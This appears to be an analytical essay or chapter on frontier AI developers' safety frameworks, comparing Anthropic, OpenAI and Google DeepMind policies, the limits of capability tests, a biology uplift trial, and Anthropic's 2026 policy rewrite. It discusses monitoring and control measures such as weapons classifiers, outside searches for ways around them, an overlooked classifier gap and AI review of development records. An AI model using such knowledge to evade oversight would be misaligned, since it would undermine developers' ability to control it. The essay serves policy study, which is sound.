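| Thresholds | A "substantial" increase in misuse risk, or success on half of a set of autonomy tasks | Four written levels in each of four fields, without test scores |
| Testing interval | Every 4x increase in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever needed, including at any increase of more than 2x in effective compute |
| Safeguards | Specific security and misuse protections for ASL-3 | Whatever brings risk down to Medium for release, or to High for further development |
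| Higher levels | ASL-4 left undefined until the company reaches ASL-3 | Defined up to Critical, but provisional |
| Revision | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | Company leaders decide on the advice of an internal group, and the board can reverse them |
| Exceptions | Looser rules in an extreme emergency | None |

Anthropic was more specific about safeguards than OpenAI. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and that even states could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if leading experts had spent at least dozens of hours on each danger trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it. Anthropic expected these requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. OpenAI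 mostly left the choice of safeguards to its staff, who would score each model with and without them. Only the score with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model.

OpenAI relied more on forecasts. Its restrictions applied when a model reached a level or when staff predicted that it would. In one example scenario, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and project that its successor will be Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI would then have to stop training the successor until it had sufficient safeguards. Anthropic also planned to forecast what each new model could do, but only to inform its executives and board.

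By leaving higher levels undefined, Anthropic risked preparing for them too late. It promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, so that it would always have rules for the next step. Yet in its early thoughts on ASL-4, it guessed that adequate security would take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". If so, a company that waited until ASL-3 to define ASL-4 might not have the security ready in time. Anthropic published its guesses partly so that preparation could begin earlier, but they did not oblige anyone to prepare.

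### Escape clauses and rules for revision

METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones went ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limits if it thought other developers' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had tried every other way to prevent it, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep testing for dangerous abilities and support government action to limit all developers, including itself.

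Anthropic's clause covered a rarer case, in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defense. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly "to the extent possible".

A developer that can rewrite its rules has less need for an escape clause, so the revision procedure matters at least as much as the clause. Anthropic expected most changes to be small and promised to publish each one before it took effect, but the procedure still allowed the board to approve a large change or a weaker rule. At OpenAI, anyone proposing a change had to summarize the evidence for and against it, though the company didn't promise to publish that summary.

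Anthropic also allowed for false alarms. If a model crossed the warning mark before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and study whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, staff would write new tests and update the policy before training resumed. This is sensible, since a crude first test will sometimes be wrong. METR (2024) thought that pausing to build better tests would often be the right response to a warning, but it warned that a developer under intense pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted. It called for a revision process that outsiders could trust.

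### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind (2024) defined seven "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. One was the ability to speed up AI research substantially, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

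Google DeepMind was less definite about what would follow. It described five levels of security and four levels of protection against misuse, but did not yet say which each dangerous ability would require. It also noted that nobody yet knew how to achieve the strongest level of protection against misuse. If a model reached the warning mark before adequate protections were in place, the company would either pause or take additional steps, such as designing more precise tests. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called the framework "exploratory" and hoped to have it fully in place by early 2025. One commentator titled a response *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*.

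The Seoul summit turned the practice of a few companies into an international promise. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai and the Emirati firm G42, agreed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They would set thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable", and would not develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They could change their approach later but had to explain why publicly. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty. Separately, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

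The frameworks spread, but less widely than the companies had promised. Ten of the sixteen companies appear on METR's December 2025 list of those with published frameworks. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung are among the six that don't.

All three early frameworks have since changed. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, replaced many firm commitments with public goals. OpenAI replaced its beta in 2025 and plans another revision. Google DeepMind's framework (2025) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, when it added a category called Tracked Capability Levels. The Seoul commitments are still voluntary, and four more companies have joined them.

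### How far these were plans in Mintzberg's sense

Mintzberg would probably have found little to object to in the developers' conditional promises or their frankness about how little they knew. Because the promises were conditional, the developers had to predict only the kinds of danger, not the dates. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined because definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", and it compared its policy to building an airplane while flying it. OpenAI assigned staff to look for "unknown unknowns", or dangers outside its four risk categories.

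The frameworks contained ordinary plans for the next level of danger, with a trigger, a response and somebody responsible for carrying it out. For more distant levels, Anthropic only promised to plan later, which resembles Steiner's "plan to plan", although Anthropic set a deadline. Mintzberg and Waters would probably have called the overall approach a process strategy, because it settled procedures more firmly than content.

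The developers also took some care to avoid detachment, at least on paper. OpenAI made the team that ran the tests responsible for proposing changes to the thresholds, and required it to report monthly to the company's leaders and board. At Anthropic, a designated officer would report quarterly on how well the company was carrying out its policy, including any failures.

Mintzberg's complaint about "wanting things both ways" fits better. Anthropic wrote on the first page of its framework that its commitment would "evolve over time" and also establish "clear expectations and accountability". OpenAI called its framework a "living document" while stating flatly which models it could and couldn't release. A company can pursue both flexibility and firm commitments for a while, but the two conflict as soon as a model approaches a threshold that the company has come to doubt.

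### The complaint that the frameworks were too vague

Few critics in 2023 worried that the frameworks would be too rigid. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a critic who worked on AI standards argued that developers had ignored what other dangerous industries already knew. A nuclear regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then have to show that a reactor's design meets that standard. In the United States, the design must limit serious core damage to about once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had stated which abilities would trigger more protection, but not what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

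The critic applied this to Anthropic's security standard, under which a state could still steal an ASL-3 model if it spent enough. The critic wanted forecasters and risk experts to publish estimates of how likely China or Russia was to do so in a given year, and of what would happen next. The critic also objected to the escape clauses, calling them the "white knight clause", because a developer could use one to abandon its commitments while claiming to protect the world from somebody worse. Finally, the critic doubted the central promise of gradual improvement, since nobody had shown that such a framework had ever improved substantially within a few years.

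In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a reader of OpenAI's beta raised a different objection. The reader first welcomed the document but a day later worried that the High and Critical thresholds were "way too high", and that a model might plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any field. More exact wording would not fix a threshold that is set too high.

The designers conceded much of this. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, written in October 2023, Christiano called Anthropic's tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and said that changes to the policy needed independent oversight as well as the board's approval. He also thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of human extinction was not "responsible". But he valued the concrete thresholds because people could examine them and press for better ones. He thought there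 was a well over 90% chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and guessed that a very good policy, well carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He thought regulation would still have to address the remaining risk. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a general pause had no coherent policy, whereas these frameworks specified when a company should stop.

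Christiano's figures were one person's estimates, and no developer put anything like them in its framework. Developers had a respectable reason to leave them out, since any probability of catastrophe published in 2023 would have been largely a guess, and the British aircraft planners whom Devons described had shown how easily a guess becomes an agreed figure. But without a stated limit, outsiders couldn't tell how much risk a developer was prepared to impose on them. The critic saw no need to wait for better science, because nuclear engineers had started estimating the odds of rare accidents in the 1970s, when they still understood such accidents poorly, and doing so had made the industry more careful.

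## Tests cannot settle whether a threshold has been crossed, 2024 to 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its staff had tested the model but could not say whether it had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. METR had warned in 2023 that if-then commitments would work only if the tests were accurate, and Anthropic's threshold had seemed clear until the company had to apply it to a real model. Over the next eighteen months, developers and outside researchers worked hard to get better evidence, but it settled less than they had hoped.

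### From a written threshold to a verdict

A developer turns a description of a danger into a decision about a model in five steps, each of which introduces uncertainty. It has to word the threshold, choose a test that stands in for the danger, score the model, set a cut-off and have someone judge the result.

Frameworks rarely quantify their thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is real help to a novice who wants to make a known weapon, and Anthropic's original ASL-3 threshold was a "substantial" increase in the risk of misuse. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the chance has doubled, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. Two careful people could disagree about whether that increase is substantial, and more testing wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025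 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that researchers have no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful.

The test is a proxy for the danger and may measure something else. Hong and colleagues point out that the usual biology benchmarks are factual questions and short tasks on a computer. Experts write the questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't use. A model can do very well on such a test and still be of little use to somebody who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell when an answer is wrong.

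Tests of software ability have a similar problem. METR measures this ability by a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the commentator Ramez Naam, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that either measurement is wrong. But a developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model had crossed a threshold, depending on which measurement it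 used.

Even a good proxy yields an uncertain score, because a developer can run only so many tasks.

*Illustration 1.* Suppose a framework's threshold is success on 50% of a certain kind of task, and a model solves 27 out of 50. Its score is 54%, which looks like a pass. But the 50 tasks are a sample, and the developer wants to know the model's success rate on all tasks of that kind. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every possible true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the score, meaning that 0.54 lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

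|0.54 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 50)

The values of *p* that satisfy this run from about 40% to 67%, so the true rate could be well below or well above the 50% threshold. With 50 tasks, any score from 19 to 31 leaves open whether the model has crossed it. If the model kept solving 54% of its tasks, the developer would need about 600 of them before the whole interval was above 50%.

The calculation overstates how much the test shows because it treats the 50 tasks as independent. If ten of them need the same trick, the developer has less information than 50 independent tasks would provide. The calculation also ignores errors that more tasks can't reduce. If staff prompt a model badly, its score will be too low whether they use 50 tasks or 600.

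Real scores can be worse than this. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly saturated the benchmark. It contained few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated the human completion times for those rather than measuring them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's.

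Someone has to choose the cut-off, because the danger does not change abruptly when a model's success rate goes from 49% to 51%. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that its autonomy tasks were a placeholder. The scale can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold set at ten times the current horizon would therefore allow for very different amounts of progress depending on the starting point.

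After testing, OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, much as Mintzberg's fallacy of formalization would lead one to expect. One case comes close to testing whether two competent teams would reach the same verdict. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the danger its models pose, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material, and wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR was judging Anthropic's argument, and it is possible to find an argument inadequate while believing its conclusion. Still, a clear measurement would have left much less room for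 disagreement.

### Anthropic turns on safeguards it may not need

By 2025 Anthropic's policy required the company to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if staff had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The company therefore had to show that a model did not need the stronger safeguards before it could go without them.

Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the safeguards in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, but had warned that its next models might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing the safeguards at that stage. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 standard and said it did not know whether the model required it, though it had ruled out the need for the level above. It planned to keep studying the model and said it might remove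 or adjust the protections if it found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The protections were substantial. Anthropic installed classifiers, AI systems that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow class of information about weapons. It paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights make up a very large file, the limit would slow a thief copying them and give staff a better chance of noticing.

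Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was treating the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. Two companies with differently worded thresholds and their own tests had ended up in the same position, so the problem evidently did not come from one company's clumsy drafting. OpenAI reasoned the same way about cybersecurity in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical.

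A provisional finding can make it unclear whether a company has kept its other promises. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company treated as if it had, and wondered whether Anthropic had therefore not technically broken an earlier commitment. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. If the company never determines that a model is ASL-3, it is hard to say when such a promise falls due.

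Further study did not resolve Anthropic's doubt about the biological threshold. In February 2026, nine months after the release, the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing wasn't strong evidence of high risk either, because benchmarks are a poor proxy for risk. Anthropic had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and found the results ambiguous too.

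### A trial with 153 beginners

Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one that Hong and colleagues published that month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it, and Hong and colleagues thank staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies for help with the design and operations. The trial was the largest and longest randomized test so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology.

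The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone on five tasks with harmless materials, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Together, the tasks resembled a demanding procedure that someone could also misuse. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they could try each one as often as they liked. The people who judged the results did not know which group each result came from.

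The researchers had decided in advance to count how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference this small. By the same Wilson method as before, the true completion rate could be from about 2% to 13% with AI and from about 3% to 14% without it.

Other results favored AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group reached 21 of them. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than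 the comparison they had planned.

The trial was too small because far fewer participants finished than the researchers had planned for, which was about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group. They calculated that, with so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. People who think the danger is small can therefore cite the main result, while those who are worried can reply that the trial would probably have missed an effect large enough to matter.

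The study also did not test what a skilled attacker could do. In the AI group, 40% never gave a model an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Their most useful result is probably an upper limit, since their combined estimate makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a beginner's chances of success on a typical task by more than 2.6.

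That limit applies only to the models tested, and those changed during the trial. The AI group got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the last session and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the paper came out in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double 9 ÷ 3.6 = 2.5 times during a study that takes nine months from the first test to publication. The newest models would then have time horizons 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as long as those of the models tested. If the tested models could do five-hour tasks half the time, the newest could do tasks of about 28 hours as often.

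The factor depends on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, and a 10% error either way would put the factor between 4.8 and 6.9. But the choice of tasks can matter more. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over nine months, those figures imply factors of about 3.2 and 4.3. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and a model that can handle programming tasks five times as long isn't necessarily five times as good at guiding a beginner through hands-on work. The illustration is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the new models are, though it does suggest how much could change before anyone reads the study.

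Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones. If a trial finds that an old model gives dangerous help, the result stays useful because newer models probably give at least as much. But a finding that the old model gave little help is soon almost no evidence about newer ones. A developer that waits for slow studies will therefore find it especially hard to show that its latest model is safe. Hong and colleagues recommend continuous testing for this reason, though repeating an eight-week trial for every new model would be expensive.

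### Warning marks set below the threshold

One response is to set an earlier warning mark, as Anthropic did in 2023 with a sixfold margin in effective compute. A test error then does less harm, because a model can go some way past the mark before it becomes dangerous.

The margin has to be wide when models improve quickly. At METR's estimated pace, a mark at half the dangerous time horizon gives 3.6 months' notice. To get nine months, enough for the study in the second illustration, a developer would have to set the mark below a fifth of the dangerous level. The test would also have to be accurate enough for that margin to be useful. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than a twelvefold range, and an error that large could use up the whole margin.

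Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report used a warning threshold of this kind. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. METR again reviewed the section on automated research, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

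The margin worked in one respect, since METR could be confident that there was no immediate danger even while unsure about the warning mark. But the mark was no easier to assess than the threshold it was meant to protect. Anthropic gave METR far more evidence than outsiders usually see, and much of it was open to more than one interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports significant uncertainty among both METR's and Anthropic's researchers. An early mark therefore gives a developer time, but it does not prevent disagreement over whether a model has reached it. That time is still useful if the developer builds safeguards instead of waiting for proof.

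### SaferAI's proposal for stating the risk in numbers

Critics complained in 2023 that no developer said how much risk it would accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, addresses this complaint by proposing that every developer start from a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. It cites American aviation, where regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If the harm cannot be quantified, a developer could describe a scenario in words and set a maximum probability for it, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

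To apply the tolerance, the developer then picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable sign of protection, such as a level of security. Experts estimate how likely each step in a route to harm would be at a given score and with given protections. The tolerance and the score together determine the required protection, and if the developer can't provide it, development has to stop. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year.

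Stating a tolerance would be a real improvement in one respect. A tolerance is a choice, like a speed limit, so it can be exact without measuring anything. As Campos and colleagues observe, developers currently make that choice implicitly when they pick their safeguards, and few outsiders can tell what they chose. If the tolerance were stated, people could object that 1% a year is too much. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the figure through a democratic process.

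AI developers have nothing comparable to aviation's flight records for checking estimates that link a test score to a probability of disaster. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that making such links remains "challenging" and needs better methods than exist today, and for now they would rely heavily on surveys of experts. A companion study to the laboratory trial provides a test of that approach, because it asked experts and skilled forecasters to predict the trial's results. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Both figures were far too high, and the trial did not find that AI more than doubled the success rate. If experts misjudge an eight-week experiment by this much, their estimates of a rare catastrophe should not be treated as precise and may not be even roughly right.

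Suppose a developer's tolerance is a 1% risk a year and its experts put the risk anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The developer is still in the zone of ambiguity, because its limit falls inside that range. If it publishes only the middle estimate, say 0.7%, it will appear to have met the limit. Multiplying probability by severity can also hide how bad the worst outcome would be. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million and a 0.001% annual chance of losing $500 billion both give an expected loss of $5 million a year, but only the second loss would be a national disaster, and its probability is harder for experts to estimate.

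The proposal could reduce false precision or add to it, depending on how a developer uses the estimates. If a single number decides whether a model passes, the result will look more exact than anything in the present frameworks without being more reliable. The estimates can be useful if the developer publishes the whole range, the reasons behind it and a rule for what to do when the range includes the limit. Outsiders can then see which step in the argument matters most, and later evidence can prove a forecast wrong, as it did with the trial's forecasts, whereas no evidence can refute a word like "substantial". The most natural rule for a range that includes the limit is to treat the risk as real until somebody can rule it out.

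### What precaution saves and what it costs

Precaution keeps the framework working when tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had waited for proof that Opus 4 was over the threshold, it would still have been waiting in February 2026, with more capable models already in use. Instead, it had working classifiers and tighter security from the day of release. The company says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that it has kept improving the safeguards since. The rule also gave staff practice running the safeguards before it was certain they were needed.

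Safeguards do not always work once triggered. According to the August 2026 commentary, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it therefore raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk for the earlier period. Classifiers with a gap were still better than none. Staff could find, measure and close the gap, but they cannot yet determine whether the model needed the classifiers.

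The classifiers used moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic judged the overall burden on its business reasonable. The same precautionary rule is much harder to follow when the next safeguard is a halt in development, or security that no company knows how to build. A developer that must stop unless it can rule out a danger has a strong motive to conclude that it can. Tests that leave so much to judgment give it room to do so, even if everyone involved is honest. This problem was part of the background to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

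Precautionary findings also make it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and competitors with evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, but a precautionary finding records only the company's uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that this uncertainty had made a "weak external case" for action by others. Secrecy weakens the case further. METR found much of its best evidence on automated research in Anthropic's private data, and the company removed most of that evidence from the public version because it might have helped competitors.

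The ambiguity is only part of the reason for slow government action. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favored growth and competitiveness, and a clear test result might have changed few minds in that climate. Some other companies did notice the precaution and installed similar classifiers for biological weapons, which they could do without agreeing about the danger. Getting a government to impose a costly restriction on a whole industry is harder without that agreement, because a competitor with weaker safeguards can point to the same tests and truthfully say that nobody has shown the risk to be high.

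## Anthropic gives up unilateral commitments, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic could treat Claude Opus 4 as dangerous because the necessary safeguards were achievable at a tolerable cost. At the next level, its policy required much more, including security strong enough to keep states from stealing its models, and the company was supposed to stop if it couldn't meet those requirements. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable, but Anthropic withdrew that commitment nine months later.

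Anthropic said it was repairing a badly designed rule, but many critics thought it was breaking a promise. The company's record is unusually good evidence for deciding between these two accounts, because it has published every version of the policy and given a reason for most of the changes.

### Nine versions in under three years

The table summarizes the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), supplemented by the text of the versions. Some changes could fit in either of the middle columns.

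| Version | Looser | Stricter or new | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | | First version | |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three; no preset tests or sixfold margin; autonomy tasks no longer trigger ASL-3 | Threshold for AI research; staff must show that a model is far enough below each threshold | Fixed methods went out of date, and frequent rounds crowded out better testing |
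| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for help to state weapons programs; two thresholds for AI research | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | No pledge to pause; the strongest safeguards become advice to the industry | Roadmap, Risk Reports, external review in some cases | One company cannot keep the overall risk low if others do not follow |
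| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | | AI research threshold reworded; Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | Clarity |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold requires a model that can replace scarce experts | The same threshold covers disasters on the scale of COVID-19, not only far worse ones | A closer fit to the threat |
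| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold harder to meet; full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive to share widely |

Before releasing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four places where it had not followed the letter of its rules. It had finished the round of evaluations three days late, replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy that named them, and left standard prompting techniques out of some tests. In one field, it had never designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. The company judged that these lapses had not added much risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It then loosened or removed several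 of the rules it had failed to meet.

The changelog for version 2.0 leaves out one important change. In the first version, Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organization, point out in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version widened this escape clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to press the US government for regulation. So after October 2024, every safeguard in the policy depended in principle on what competitors did.

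### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the rest went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

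Anthropic therefore divided its safeguards into two lists. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second covers what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those safeguards unilaterally.

The two lists are nearly the same for a model that could help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and expects this to meet the industry standard. The lists differ more for a model that dramatically speeds up AI research. The industry standard would then call for a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not steal the model, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably take security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research institute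 RAND, a level meant to withstand thieves working for a state. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep full records of its AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behavior, and test its models' conduct systematically. It also promises to improve its internal search for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

Anthropic also stopped listing the specific controls that future levels would require because it found such lists "overly rigid", a complaint Mintzberg would have expected. Under the policy, a developer should instead make an argument about the risk that covers specified attackers and dangers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave less explanation for removing radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with a lower threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

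Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a published list of nonbinding goals with target dates, covering security, safeguards, policy and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). Anthropic grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to make goals easier merely because it cannot reach them.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must say how much risk remains after its safeguards, whether it has crossed any thresholds, and why the benefits justify continuing. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

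Anthropic must get an external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. A reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic then reads an almost complete version and publishes an assessment. Anthropic could therefore have gone years without a compulsory review, though it said it would seek reviews earlier and had already started a pilot.

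The provisions about competitors contain what remains of the promise to stop. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety matches theirs. Neither promise applies if three companies are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. Yet this is the situation the company said it was preparing for. Both promises also depend on information about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. A third provision commits it to a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a competitor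 has adopted at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay anything in the meantime.

### Karnofsky's case against binding promises

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the new approach the next month. He accepts much of the responsibility for the change. He thinks the old design was wrong, and doesn't present replacing it as a sad necessity.

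Karnofsky argues that when a company promises today what it will do in two years, the promise helps only if the company has correctly guessed what the right thing to do will be. A promise based on a bad guess makes the right thing harder to do, so the less sure a company is of its guess, the less it should bind itself. He came to think that good binding promises were harder to write than he had supposed, partly because he had imagined a clear line between safe and dangerous models, and the evidence turned out to be ambiguous.

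Karnofsky also thinks that unreachable goals distort priorities. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within about two years their models would reach the levels where the old policy seemed to require protection against states. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff had worked urgently toward ASL-3 because they could see how to get there. At the next level, they could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline came late. He thinks even the ASL-3 security work may have been unbalanced, because it focused on theft of model weights at the expense of duller measures that would have protected the company against many threats. He compares a good goal to a runner's personal best, because trying to beat it gets more out of most runners than trying for the world record.

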